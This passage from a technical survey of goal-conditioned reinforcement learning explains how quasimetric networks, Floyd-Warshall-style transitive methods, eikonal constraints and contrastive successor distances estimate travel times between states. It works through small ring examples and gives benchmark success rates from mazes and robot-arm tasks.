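With a robot arm, an IQE tended to do worse than an ordinary network. Kang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second learning method at three settings. At each network's best setting, the ordinary network succeeded at moving a single cube 47 percent of the time and the IQE 28 percent. With two cubes, the IQE was slightly ahead, at 40 percent to 37. The effect of the restriction therefore depends on the task as well as the learning method.

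### When a symmetric distance still helps

A Hilbert representation uses the Euclidean distance between two embeddings as a goal-conditioned value:

V(s,g) = −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖₂

Earlier work used it mainly to learn embeddings for planning and other tasks. *Hierarchical Distance Decomposition for Minimum-Action-Distance Estimation* (2026) describes how to train it by temporal-difference learning without recorded actions. For each recorded transition, the method takes a goal from later in the same trajectory with probability 0.625 and from anywhere in the dataset otherwise. It uses an expectile loss, a squared error that penalises underestimates of the value calculated from the next state more than overestimates, so the estimate leans towards the best outcomes in the data. Kang and colleagues use the same kind of loss, and in mazes they weight underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates.

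Kang and colleagues also proposed a less restricted design, the latent alignment network (LAN). Like one of the designs that Schaul and colleagues had tried, it embeds states and goals separately and takes the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings, so the result need not be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality.

The next table gives the success rates, in percent, of an agent that chooses subgoals on the way to its goal. For every design except the ordinary network, Kang and colleagues tried three strengths of a penalty on sudden changes in value, and the table shows each design's best result. The maze datasets contain only short trajectories, so the agent has to stitch them together.

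| Task | Ordinary | Hilbert | IQE | MRN | LAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze, humanoid | 3 | 83 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Giant maze, four-legged robot | 2 | 77 | 78 | 73 | 78 |
| Giant maze, moving point | 0 | 46 | 45 | 29 | 91 |
| Robot arm, one cube | 15 | 40 | 34 | 35 | 79 |
| Robot arm, drawers and locks | 38 | 14 | 26 | 31 | 87 |

In the mazes, the symmetric distance did about as well as the IQE or better. An agent can walk along a corridor in either direction, so symmetry probably does little harm there. Any of these designs may also be better than an ordinary network at giving different values to nearby points on opposite sides of a wall. The ordinary network's results come from a baseline agent that also represents subgoals differently, so the network may not account for the whole gap. In the task with drawers and locks, all three designs that obey the triangle inequality did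 worse than the baseline, and the symmetric one did worst. LAN, which does not have to obey the inequality, was at or near the top in every row.

Wang and Isola found a hint of this in 2022, when they tested different critics in a grid world with one-way doors. Quasimetric networks needed less data than ordinary ones, but some symmetric embeddings did about as well.

The shape of the embedding space can matter too. In *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026) replaced Euclidean distance with distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from any point. It can therefore hold the branches of a tree with very little distortion. They measured routes in a U-shaped maze and found that route lengths were close to straight-line distances over short ranges, but more like the lengths of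 paths through a tree over long ranges.

When two goals were about equally far away in a straight line but had routes of very different lengths, the hyperbolic critic recognised the longer route more often than the Euclidean critic did. In a humanoid maze, a hyperbolic agent with 64 layers did better than a Euclidean agent with 1,024 layers, and trained more than 12 times faster. Hyperbolic distance is symmetric, but the critic embeds goals separately from states and actions, so its estimates can be asymmetric. The hyperbolic space did not suit a humanoid task without walls, where the shortest routes are straight lines.

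## Learning from the triangle inequality

A quasimetric network always satisfies the triangle inequality, but it can still get every distance wrong. For instance, it could put all the rooms in the ring at distance zero from each other. Training has to find the quasimetric that gives the optimal distances, and it can rely largely on the inequality to do so. Some methods push states as far apart as the known length of each step allows. Others join two known routes to find the length of a longer one.

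### Pushing states apart

Wang and colleagues explain Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning (QRL), their method for training a quasimetric network, with a physical analogy. A state and a goal are two objects connected by several chains of different lengths. Each chain is a route between them, and each link is one step, with a length equal to the step's cost. If someone pulls the objects apart, the shortest chain goes taut first, and the distance between the objects is then the length of that chain.

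QRL looks for the distance d that solves this problem:

maximize the average of d(s,g), subject to d(s,s′) ≤ c(s,s′) for every step from s to s′.

The average covers random pairs of states and goals, and c(s,s′) is the cost of the step. In the ring, the four doors limit the distances from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A to at most 1 each. The triangle inequality then limits every other distance. For example, the distance from A to D can be at most 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The 12 distances between different rooms add up to at most 24, and they reach 24 only if each is at its own limit. The solution is therefore the table of shortest arrival times.

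Every part of the rule is necessary. The limits stop the distances from growing forever, and the push apart stops them from all being zero. An ordinary network could put D a million steps from A, because no single step leads from A to D and nothing would require that distance to be consistent with the others. With a symmetric distance, the limit on D to A would also apply to A to D. The best Euclidean solution is then a square with sides of length 1, which puts D one step from A instead of three.

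QRL can learn the distance between two rooms from single steps, without seeing a whole trip between them. The two trips in the earlier dataset cover all four doors, so QRL gets the distance from A to D right even though neither trip goes from A to D. If the dataset had no step through the door from D to A, nothing would limit the learned distance from D to the other rooms, and training would keep increasing it.

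### What the recovery theorems assume

Wang and colleagues prove that QRL finds the optimal distance for almost every pair of states and goals that its sampling can produce. The theorem assumes deterministic transitions, a search over all quasimetrics, and a limit on the distance across every possible step. The optimal distance satisfies these limits. No quasimetric that satisfies them can be longer for any pair, because the triangle inequality caps it at the sum of the limits along the shortest route. QRL maximizes the average distance, so its solution cannot be shorter than the optimal distance for a noticeable share of pairs. If the data omit some steps, the same argument shows that QRL finds the length of the shortest route through the recorded ones.

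Real networks only approximate quasimetrics. A second theorem covers a network family that can match any quasimetric to within ε/2, trained so that the learned distance across each step exceeds the step's cost by at most ε. The learned distances are then at most (1 + ε) times the optimal ones, and the share of pairs that fall below this bound by more than δ is at most ε/δ times the average optimal distance. If ε is 0.01 and the average optimal distance is 50 steps, at most 10 percent of pairs fall below the bound by more than 5 steps.

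This theorem also assumes that the set of states is compact and that the optimal value is continuous. The proof also requires each step to add at least 1 to the distance, an assumption Wang and colleagues do not mention. Different states are then at least 1 apart, but continuity requires neighbouring states to be almost 0 apart, so the assumptions can hold together only if the number of states is finite.

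The guarantee is weak at the settings used in the experiments. ε is always 0.25, so the theorem does not rule out shortfalls smaller than a quarter of the average distance. The experiments also limit only the average squared excess over all steps, not the excess at each step.

During training, a weight on the limits rises while the steps are too long and falls once they are short enough. Pushing distant states further apart slowed training, so large distances count for less in the average. In most of the experiments, an extra step of distance has about half its full weight at 500 steps and less than one percent at 1,000. The exact theorem still holds with these weights, because the optimal distance is the longest possible for every pair of states at once.

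To choose an action, the agent also has to predict where each action leads. QRL trains another network to predict the embedding of the next state. If the predicted and actual embeddings are at most δ apart in both directions, then by the triangle inequality their distances to any goal differ by at most δ. Accurate single-step predictions are therefore enough, even when the goal is far away.

### Which ingredient matters

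Wang and colleagues compared the ingredients in MountainCar, a standard problem in which a car must reach the top of a hill. Gravity and momentum make travel times very different in the two directions. They divided position and velocity into 160 values each, which gives 25,600 states, few enough to calculate the true distances. They used data from an agent that acted at random, 199,888 transitions in total.

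In the harder test, the agents had 200 steps to get close to each of nine goals, starting from every state in turn. A score of 100 means an agent did as well as a planner that knows all the transitions. The table shows agents that trained on many goals, along with a planner that knows only the recorded transitions.

| Method | Nine goals | Hilltop |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 85.6 | 95.9 |
| QRL's objective, symmetric distance | 73.3 | 96.1 |
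| Q-learning, quasimetric network | 85.5 | 96.3 |
| Q-learning, ordinary network | 22.1 | 89.3 |
| Contrastive learning, quasimetric network | 72.3 | 83.9 |
| Perfect planning with recorded transitions | 75.9 | 69.2 |

The symmetric version differs from QRL only in its distance, so the 12-point gap on nine goals shows how much asymmetry helped. Asymmetry made no difference for the hilltop.

Both Q-learning agents trained on relabelled goals. Changing to a quasimetric network raised the score from 22.1 to 85.5, far more than the minor benefit that Wang and colleagues expect from such networks in standard algorithms. The quasimetric agent also had QRL's model of the next state, so the change of network may not explain the whole gain.

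QRL scored almost the same, so on this task its objective led to no better control than Q-learning with a similar network. But plots of the learned values show that QRL learned the structure of the true distances earlier and in finer detail.

Contrastive learning estimates the travel times of the agent that produced the data, which here acted at random. With the same kind of network as QRL, the method scored 13 points lower, which suggests how much an agent loses by learning values for the behaviour in the data instead of optimal values.

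QRL also beat the planner that used only the recorded transitions. QRL's network must have filled in missing transitions from similar recorded ones, and the theorems do not cover this kind of generalization.

The same 2023 paper also reports larger tests. In three mazes where a point moves towards random goals, QRL averaged 163 and contrastive learning 151, on a scale where a hand-written controller scores 100. With a single fixed goal, QRL had the best average of the learned methods, but two of them beat it in the smallest maze. In simulated robot-arm tasks learned by interaction, QRL reached contrastive learning's final success rate with about a fifth of the data when pushing an object and a little over a third when sliding one.

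Quasimetric networks in a Q-learning-style method worked very well in MountainCar but were among the worst on the robot arms. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the arms' continuous actions. With continuous actions, the critic learns the values of a second network's policy, and those values may not form a quasimetric.

### Joining two routes

QRL relies on training to push each distance up to its limit. The alternative is to calculate long distances from short ones, as the Floyd-Warshall algorithm (1962) does for graphs. The algorithm starts with a table of one-step distances, with infinity everywhere else. It then takes each state w in turn as a possible intermediate stop, and for every pair s and g it replaces D(s,g) with D(s,w) + D(w,g) if the sum is smaller.

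In the ring, using A as the stop shows that D to B takes two steps. Using B as the stop shows that A to C takes two steps and D to C takes three. Using C shows that B to D takes two and A to D takes three, and using D gives the remaining three distances. The table is complete after one pass through the four rooms.

Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *Floyd-Warshall Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the algorithm to an agent without a map. After every move, the agent takes the state it has just left as the stop w and checks for all pairs whether going through w is better than the best route known so far. The method uses total reward instead of the number of steps, so the inequality is reversed and the agent keeps the larger value. It can extend a route by many steps in one update, while DG-learning always uses the next state as the stop and so extends a route by one step. But it also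 needs more computation. On a grid with 100 squares and four actions, it goes through all 40,000 entries after each move, while DG-learning updates 100.

In a grid of four rooms with narrow doorways, the agent earned about twice the median reward of the next best method. The other methods included Q-learning and an agent that learned a model of the environment. Dhiman and colleagues found Kaelbling's 1993 work several weeks after submitting their paper, and acknowledged that its main contribution was similar to theirs.

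With arrival values, adding distances becomes multiplying values, and the rule is

V(s,g) ← max over w of V(s,w) × V(w,g).

In the ring with γ = 0.9, going from A to D through C gives 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729, the correct value. Park and colleagues developed this rule into Transitive RL, a method for neural networks and fixed datasets. Like QRL, it assumes deterministic transitions.

### Why fewer rounds can be enough

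Temporal-difference learning extends correct distance estimates by one step per round. Starting from correct one-step distances, it needs seven more rounds to estimate the distance to a goal eight steps away. Joining routes can double the distance covered each round, from one step to two, then four, then eight, so three rounds are enough. For a trip of 3,000 steps, joining routes could take 12 rounds instead of 2,999.

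In the best case, every stop is halfway. Transitive RL instead picks a random state between the start and end of a recorded segment, so the longer of the two pieces is on average at most three quarters of the whole. Park and colleagues use this to prove that, if each value has its own table entry, a segment of n steps needs at most log n / log(4/3) rounds on average. For 3,000 steps, this bound is about 28 rounds.

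They also argue that fewer rounds let less error build up, but the number of rounds cannot be the whole explanation. An eight-step trip takes seven joins however it is divided, so if every join added the same error to the distance, both methods would end up with the same total. The clearer benefit is that information about a distant goal arrives sooner, so long-range estimates spend less of the training relying on outdated short-range ones.

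### Restraining the choice of stop

Taking the maximum is safe in a table with correct entries, but dangerous in a network with errors. With thousands of possible stops, taking the maximum tends to select those whose values are too high. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the goal is 300 steps away, so the true value is 0.049. If the network wrongly gives each half of a route through some stop a value of 0.5, the product is 0.25, which is the value of a goal only 138 steps away. This error then enters the value of every longer route that includes the trip.

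Transitive RL therefore considers only stops that lie between s and g on the same recorded trajectory. Such a stop is on a route from s to g, though perhaps not the shortest. The method also replaces the maximum with an expectile loss, which in these experiments weights underestimates by 0.7 and overestimates by 0.3. For segments of at most one step, it uses the exact values.

Another option is to give short segments more weight, because long ones depend on them. This often helped in the shorter tasks, but Park and colleagues turned it off for the three long tasks below. Choosing stops at random from the whole dataset made the results much worse.

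The restriction limits stitching in the same way as relabelling only with goals from the same trip. With the dataset of two trips through the ring, Transitive RL never trains on going from A to D. It can still improve a recorded route if other trajectories contain faster versions of its parts.

The main experiments used datasets of a billion transitions. In one task, a simulated humanoid navigates a giant maze. In the other two, a robot arm presses buttons to solve puzzles on grids of 4 by 5 and 4 by 6. The table gives success rates in percent.

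| Method | Humanoid maze | 4 × 5 puzzle | 4 × 6 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference, one step | 3 | 19 | 13 |
| Monte Carlo | 79 | 47 | 37 |
| QRL | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum over eight random stops | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Transitive RL | 79 | 97 | 51 |

Transitive RL was the only method based on the triangle inequality that scored more than a few percent. In the maze it only tied with Monte Carlo learning, which does no joining, so the puzzles are stronger evidence. Temporal-difference learning could do about as well as Transitive RL if its updates spanned many steps, but the number of steps had to be tuned for each task.

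On ten shorter tasks, Transitive RL had the best average by a small margin. But in a large maze for a four-legged robot, it reached 46 percent, compared with 67 for QRL and 85 for contrastive learning.

### Learning short segments first

Transitive RL trains on segments in random order, so it often calculates a long distance from short ones that it hasn't learned yet. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) introduces DCRL, which trains on the shorter segments first. DCRL repeatedly halves a recorded segment until only single steps are left, which produces a tree of segments. It then trains on the tree from the single steps up to the whole segment. To keep the training data varied, it works through 128 trees at the same time.

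This procedure computes the value of each segment as the product of the values of its halves. It doesn't choose a stop, so it takes no maximum that could favor overestimated values. This makes the estimates more reliable, but they describe the recorded route, including its detours and delays.

DCRL therefore trains the same network with a second loss, which uses multistep temporal-difference learning. For goals from anywhere in the dataset, this loss moves the value of a state towards γⁿ times the value of the state n steps later, favouring higher targets. This lets DCRL find shorter routes that combine parts of different trajectories.

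DCRL scored 93 percent in the humanoid maze and 100 and 87 percent on the two puzzles. Across these three tasks and two others with four and eight cubes, it averaged 64 percent, compared with 45 for Transitive RL and 55 for the best earlier method, which uses a hierarchy of policies. The hierarchical method was clearly better on the cube tasks, scoring 74 percent with four cubes compared with DCRL's 37.

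Jeon and Lee emphasise that halving keeps the number of successive rounds logarithmic even in the worst case. In Transitive RL, an unlucky series of random stops can make that number as large as the number of steps. However, their own comparisons suggest that the training order matters more than the halving. Success in the humanoid maze stayed practically unchanged, at 92 percent, when they cut segments at random places but still trained on short pieces first. It dropped to 18 percent when they kept the halves but trained on the longest pieces first.

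Both losses were necessary. Across ten standard tasks, the full method averaged 68 percent, compared with 39 percent without the recursive trees and 45 percent without the second loss. Restoring the maximum over stops lowered the average by six points.

### Constraining the slope of the distance

QRL's limits apply only along recorded steps. A robot's state can usually change in many other directions, and the network has to extrapolate how the distance varies along them. In a continuous space, one can instead constrain how steeply the distance changes around any point.

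Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning*, derive such a constraint from the triangle inequality. If an agent moves from s to s′ in a short time Δt, and time is the only cost, then

d(s,g) ≤ Δt + d(s′,g).

In other words, the distance to the goal cannot fall faster than one unit per unit of time. If the agent takes the best action, the distance falls at exactly this rate. Suppose also that the agent can move in every direction at speed 1. The best direction is then the one in which the distance falls most steeply, so the steepest slope must be exactly 1:

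‖∇d(s,g)‖ = 1.

This is the eikonal equation, which gives the method its name. Training still pushes states apart, but it now penalises slopes that differ from 1 instead of steps that are too long. It needs only states and goals, such as free positions on a map, and no recorded transitions.

The assumption that the agent moves equally fast in all directions is strong. It implies that the agent can retrace any route in the same time, so the true distance is symmetric and there can be no one-way doors. Giammarino and Qureshi prove that their method approximately recovers the optimal distance, but only within a convex region without obstacles. The shortest route in such a region is a straight line, so the theorem does not cover the detours that make mazes difficult.

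The constraint also helped in mazes. For a moving point in a giant maze, the success rate rose from 69 percent with QRL to 82 percent, and the share of time steps in which the agent touched a wall fell from 60 percent to 18 percent. Part of the improvement may come from the policy, because the new agent chose subgoals and the QRL agent did not.

With a four-legged robot in a giant maze, the new method succeeded only 8 percent of the time, while a hierarchical version succeeded 59 percent of the time. The hierarchical version applies the constraint only to the robot's position on the floor, uses the resulting distance to choose subgoals, and uses an ordinary critic for the walking. When a robot arm had to move a single cube, this version succeeded only 12 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for a similar hierarchical method without the constraint. Giammarino and Qureshi explain that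 touching an object changes the value abruptly, which conflicts with a constant slope.

Calculating slopes can also make training unstable when states have many dimensions. *Mollified Value Learning* (Viswanath, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids slopes by sampling random points around each state. It penalises the network only if the value rises, on average, by more than the average distance to these points. This condition is much looser than requiring a slope of 1. If the value changes steadily across the neighbourhood, rises on one side cancel falls on the other, and with enough samples even a very steep slope goes unpenalised. The penalty therefore acts mainly on sharp local dips.

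The looser, averaged condition suited the robot arm. With the same way of representing goals, the success rate on the single-cube task was 91 percent with the averaged condition, 1 percent with the slope constraint, and 89 percent with neither. The averaged condition's advantage there was mostly that it did not lower the success rate. In a task with several objects, it raised the success rate from 72 to 84 percent. The slope constraint did better in the giant maze for a moving point, where it reached 73 percent, compared with 57 percent for the averaged condition.

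### What an agent can reach in a short time

A car cannot move directly sideways, but a driver can shift it slightly to one side by turning the wheel, moving forward, turning back and reversing. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, from October 2026, uses a simplified version of this manoeuvre to show what constraints based on a single instant miss. If each of the four parts takes 0.1 units of time, the car shifts sideways by 0.01 units in 0.4 units of time, an average speed of 0.025. As the parts get shorter, the average speed falls towards zero.

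A constraint based on the car's possible movements at one instant therefore doesn't limit how steeply the distance can change sideways. The eikonal constraint has the opposite problem, since it is only right if the car can move sideways as easily as it drives forward. The manoeuvre gives a sensible limit when it lasts 0.4 units of time. The car then needs 40 units of time for each unit of sideways movement, so the sideways slope can be at most 40.

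The method, called ReQRL, applies this idea to all the movements an agent can make in k steps. The movement that brings the agent closest to the goal must reduce the distance by exactly the cost of k steps, and ReQRL predicts this reduction from the slope of the distance at the starting point. It estimates the possible movements by fitting a linear model to the recorded transitions. It handles walls separately, by mapping where the recorded agents have been and penalising distances that get shorter towards a wall.

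In a large humanoid maze where the data contain only short trips, ReQRL succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the hierarchical eikonal method and 3 percent for QRL. The comparison with the eikonal method is better evidence of the constraint's effect, because that method shares most of its architecture with ReQRL. ReQRL also did much better than the eikonal method with a simulated car in a giant maze, succeeding 60 percent of the time versus 13 percent when the recorded trips were long, and 45 percent versus 5 percent when they were short.

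ReQRL requires researchers to choose the coordinates that matter for the goal, such as the position on the floor. Its experiments cover only mazes, and a method that stitches trajectories together with a graph did better in some of them. In a giant maze for a four-legged robot, with short recorded trips as data, the graph method reached 72 percent and ReQRL reached 67 percent.

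## Distances from predicting which states come later

In the large maze for a four-legged robot, contrastive learning beat both QRL and Transitive RL, although it uses no step costs and does not rely on the triangle inequality. It learns to predict which states tend to follow a given state and action. Some algebra turns these predictions into distances, but the distances reflect how the agents that produced the data behaved. Recovering the shortest distances requires additional conditions.

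### A classifier for real and random futures

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turns goal-reaching into a classification problem. For each recorded state s and action a, the method draws a number of steps k with probability (1 − γ)γ^k and takes the state k steps later in the same trajectory as a positive example. A negative example is a state that followed some other, randomly chosen state and action. The critic learns to tell the positives from the negatives.

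The critic f(s,a,g) is a dot product of two embeddings, one for the state and action together and one for the goal. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns it into the probability that g is a positive example. Training needs no rewards or bootstrapping, so it is a form of Monte Carlo learning.

To see what an ideal critic learns, suppose that the agent's walk stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, including the very first moment. The discounted occupancy μ(g|s) is the probability that the walk stops in g:

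μ(g|s) = (1 − γ) × (P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + …)

Here Pₖ is the probability that the agent is in g after k steps. In the ring with the policy "always go" and γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in A is back in A after 4, 8, 12 steps and so on, so μ(A|A) = 0.1 × (1 + 0.656 + 0.430 + …) = 0.291. The occupancies of B, C and D are 0.262, 0.236 and 0.212, and the four occupancies add up to 1.

For a given s and a, the state g turns up as a positive example with frequency μ(g|s,a) and as a negative example with frequency p(g), which is how common g is in the data. The best possible classifier therefore gives it the probability μ/(μ + p). In the ring, p is 0.25 for every room, so for an agent in A the probability for C is 0.236/(0.236 + 0.25), or 0.485. Setting 1/(1 + e^(−f)) equal to μ/(μ + p) and solving for f gives

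f(s,a,g) = log( μ(g|s,a) / p(g) ).

The numerator is a goal-conditioned value. If the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ for every step it spends at g, its expected return is μ(g|s,a). For a fixed goal, p(g) is the same for all actions, so the action with the highest score also has the highest value.

*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) reaches a similar ratio through Q-learning. In a continuous space with noise, the probability of hitting a goal exactly is zero, so the method learns the density of the agent's future states at a goal, relative to how often training selects that goal. The contrastive critic's ratio also compares densities, so it too makes sense in continuous spaces. It also requires that the negative examples can include every goal found among the positive ones, a condition that *Arrive and Survive* (2026) states explicitly.

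### Whose future the critic describes

The positive examples come from recorded trajectories, so the critic learns what happened after the recorded agents took each action. If the data come from the agent that tosses a coin in each room, the predictions reflect all the time it spends waiting. The method explained below converts these predictions into a distance of 5.7 steps from A to D, although the shortest trip takes three.

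The recorded agents often had different goals. The critic is trained on their pooled trajectories, so it estimates how likely g is to come later regardless of what the agent was trying to reach. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this is the value of an average policy, not of a policy that aims for g.

A second network learns to choose the actions with the highest scores, and the resulting policy can be better than the one that produced the data. In the ring, "go" scores higher than "wait" in every room, even if the data come from the coin-tossing agent, because going now is faster than waiting now if the agent tosses coins for every later move. The new agent therefore takes the shortest route, although its critic overstates every distance. This works less well when the recorded agents moved slowly along a short route and quickly along a longer one, because the critic then scores the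 longer one higher.

Eysenbach and colleagues describe training on a fixed dataset as one step of approximate policy improvement. If the new policy collects more data and the critic trains on it, the next policy can improve again. Their proof assumes finitely many states and actions and an ideal critic. It also requires excluding trajectories whose probability depends strongly on the goal the agent was pursuing. In their experiments this filter could lower performance, so they didn't use it for the main results.

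Those results were good for such a simple method. When agents learned by interaction, only the contrastive agent learned to move an object from one bin to another. When it saw only camera images, its success rate on this task and a pushing task stayed below 50 percent, but the other methods made no progress. It also beat all the earlier methods in five of six offline mazes for a four-legged robot. The strongest of these methods used temporal-difference learning but did not relabel goals, which may explain part of the difference.

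Predictions about recorded behaviour can also mislead when the recorded agent knew something the learner doesn't. Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe a windy corridor next to a pool of lava. An expert who can feel the wind walks forward when it is favourable and pauses when it isn't. In the data, walking forward almost always leads to the goal, so the critic scores it highly. A learner that cannot feel the wind then walks forward whatever the wind and sometimes ends up in the lava. More data of the same kind would not help, because the recordings never show what happens when someone walks forward in a bad wind. Huang and colleagues instead train the critic on simulated trips, using a deliberately pessimistic model of the outcomes that the data don't determine.

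### Why the critic is not yet a distance

A higher score from the critic means that a goal is more likely to come later, so the negated score looks like a natural distance. In the ring, it almost works as one. The next table shows trips from A under "always go", with γ = 0.9.

| From A to | Occupancy | Negated critic | After subtracting the self-distance | In steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.291 | −0.151 | 0 | 0 |
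| B | 0.262 | −0.046 | 0.105 | 1 |
| C | 0.236 | 0.060 | 0.211 | 2 |
| D | 0.212 | 0.165 | 0.316 | 3 |

The rooms are in the right order and the gaps between them are equal, but the numbers are not valid distances. The distance from A to itself is negative. The triangle inequality also fails, because the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to −0.092, which is less than the 0.060 from A to C.

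Subtracting the self-distance, −0.151, from every entry solves both problems. The results are multiples of −log γ, which is 0.105, so dividing by it gives whole numbers of steps.

In the ring, every room has the same self-distance, so subtracting one constant is enough. In general, each goal needs its own correction. The agent that waits in A with probability 0.9 at each step, whatever its goal, and otherwise goes straight through the doors spends most of its time in A, so A is ten times as common in its data as B. The self-distance is −0.04 for A and −0.69 for B. The negated critic is 0.06 from A to B and 0.27 from B to A, so getting from A to B looks easier. The corrected distances are 7.1 steps from A to B and 3 from B to A. The uncorrected scores reverse the order because they also depend on how common each goal is and how long the agent stays there.

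This does no harm when choosing an action, since all the scores being compared have the same goal. The triangle inequality, however, compares distances to different goals.

### The successor distance

The correction works because of an identity that Myers and colleagues proved in 2024. If V(s,g) is the arrival value, the expected value of γ^T, then for any fixed policy

μ(g|s) = V(s,g) × μ(g|g).

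The agent spends no time in g before it first arrives there. From then on, its future is the same as that of an agent that started in g, but delayed by T steps, which multiplies the occupancy by γ^T. By the Markov property, what happens after arrival does not depend on how long the trip took, so averaging over T gives the identity. In the ring, the occupancy of C from A is 0.81 × 0.291 = 0.236, as in the table.

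The identity splits the ideal critic into two parts:

f(s,g) = log V(s,g) + log( μ(g|g) / p(g) ).

The second part depends only on the goal. It is also the critic's score for the goal paired with itself, because V(g,g) = 1. Subtracting one score from the other therefore leaves

f(g,g) − f(s,g) = −log V(s,g).

This is the successor distance for a fixed policy, and dividing it by −log γ gives the base-γ logarithm of the arrival value. A critic that learned how much time the agent spends at each goal thus also contains the discounted time of first arrival. (In the published paper, one version of this formula lacks the logarithm and another lacks a minus sign.)

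When the agent can choose its policy, Myers and colleagues define the successor distance as the smallest value of log( μ(g|g)/μ(g|s) ) that any policy achieves. The policy with the highest arrival value achieves this minimum, because the ratio equals 1/V(s,g). Whatever the agent does after reaching g affects both occupancies equally, so it cancels out. By the earlier two-part-policy argument, the resulting distance obeys the triangle inequality even with random transitions.

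This works only if the occupancy includes the present moment. Eysenbach and colleagues instead define their reward by the next state. If the count started at the next step, an agent in A would not be in A again until step 4, and the subtraction would put B at −3 steps from A.

Ignoring what happens after arrival makes the number a proper distance, but some tasks require the agent to stay at its goal. A robot told to walk at a certain speed has not succeeded if it reaches that speed for an instant and then falls. *ChronoSRL* therefore predicts separately when the agent first arrives and how much time it then spends near the goal. Its policy maximizes a weighted sum of the two, and the weight on staying increases with the share of training examples in which the episode ends early, for instance in a fall. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, *ChronoSRL* was the only one of four methods,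 including contrastive learning, that learned to hold the requested speeds and positions.

### Two ways to learn it

The difference between two of a trained critic's scores estimates the successor distance, but errors in the critic can make this estimate violate the triangle inequality. Myers and colleagues therefore train a quasimetric network, the corrected MRN, in two versions of Contrastive Metric Distillation (CMD).

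The one-step version builds the correction into the critic. It defines

f(s,a,g) = c(g) − d(s,a,g),

where d is the quasimetric network and c is an ordinary network that sees only the goal. Training uses a multiple-choice form of the classification task, in which the critic has to match each state and action in a batch with the state that really followed. A quasimetric gives every point a distance of zero to itself, so d cannot absorb the self-distances and c has to learn them. After training, the method discards c and uses d to choose actions.

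The two-step version starts with an ordinary contrastive critic, estimates each distance by subtraction, and then trains a separate quasimetric network on the estimates. If a goal followed a state in the data, training allows their distance in the new network to exceed the estimate only by a small margin. For all pairs in a batch, including unrelated ones, training penalises distances below the estimate. This version suits cases where a trained contrastive critic already exists.

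The dataset with one trip from A to C and another from C through D to A shows how the two-step version can find new routes. No recorded trip leads from A to D, so D is practically unreachable from A according to the contrastive critic, and training pushes the two far apart. But the recorded trips limit the distances from A to C and from C to D, and the triangle inequality then limits the distance from A to D. QRL works in much the same way, but here the limits come from recorded trips of any length, not just single steps.

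Myers and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional navigation task. They recorded four types of trajectories, each running in only one direction, so travelling between many pairs of places required combining types. Their agent reached about 80 percent of randomly chosen goals, compared with about 50 percent for the best earlier method. One competing method started from the same contrastive embeddings, so the quasimetric network probably explains the agent's advantage over that method. Myers and colleagues attribute the agent's advantage over QRL to a distance that remains well defined when transitions are random. But QRL also trains its network differently, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

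They then used the six offline mazes from the 2022 experiments. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Maze and dataset | CMD, one step | CMD, two steps | QRL | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 90 | 97 | 77 | 80 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 90 | 91 | 80 | 78 |
| Medium, play | 78 | 72 | 77 | 73 |
| Medium, diverse | 83 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| Large, play | 68 | 59 | 53 | 49 |
| Large, diverse | 75 | 64 | 52 | 54 |

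The one-step version averaged 81 percent, the two-step version 76, QRL 69 and contrastive learning 67. The gap was widest in the large mazes, where combining trajectories matters most. Myers and colleagues limited the comparison to small networks. The contrastive results are identical to those Eysenbach and colleagues had reported for an agent with five critics, so differences between the two implementations may also contribute to the gap.

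Both versions start from what the recorded agents did, and neither calculates the minimum over policies in the definition of the successor distance. If a single policy that ignores the goal produced all the data, its distances already satisfy the triangle inequality, and an ideal quasimetric network would reproduce them. With the coin-tossing agent's data, the learned distance from A to D would still be 5.7 steps. The network can find shorter distances only where the contrastive estimates violate the triangle inequality, either because the data are limited or because they come from agents with different goals.

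### From recorded behaviour to the best behaviour

Myers and colleagues introduced Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD) in 2025 to close this gap. TMD keeps the contrastive loss and a quasimetric network, and adds two conditions that the optimal distances satisfy.

One of them, action invariance, sets the distance from a state to the same state paired with any action to zero. Together with the triangle inequality, this means that

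d(s,g) ≤ d((s,a),g) for every action a.

A state is therefore never farther from the goal than that state paired with its best action. For the coin-tossing agent, C is one step from D when paired with "go" and 2.9 steps when paired with "wait". The recorded distance from C, 1.9 steps, is a blend of the two, and action invariance lowers it to one step.

The other condition, one-step consistency, connects an action to the states it can lead to:

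e^(−d((s,a),g)) = γ × the average of e^(−d(s′,g)) over the next states s′.

Since e^(−d) is an arrival value, one-step consistency is the ordinary rule of temporal-difference learning. It averages over possible outcomes without searching for the best next action, and the coin-tossing agent's distances already satisfy it. But once action invariance shortens the distance from a state, one-step consistency passes the improvement back to the actions that lead there. Q-learning achieves the same effect by explicitly finding the best next action, which is difficult when there are infinitely many actions.

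In the ring, one round of corrections is enough. Consistency makes the distance from each room paired with "go" to the next room one step, and action invariance makes the distance from the room itself one step too. The triangle inequality then adds up these steps, so the distance from A to D falls from 5.7 steps to three. Random transitions can require more rounds, because each improvement changes the averages for earlier actions.

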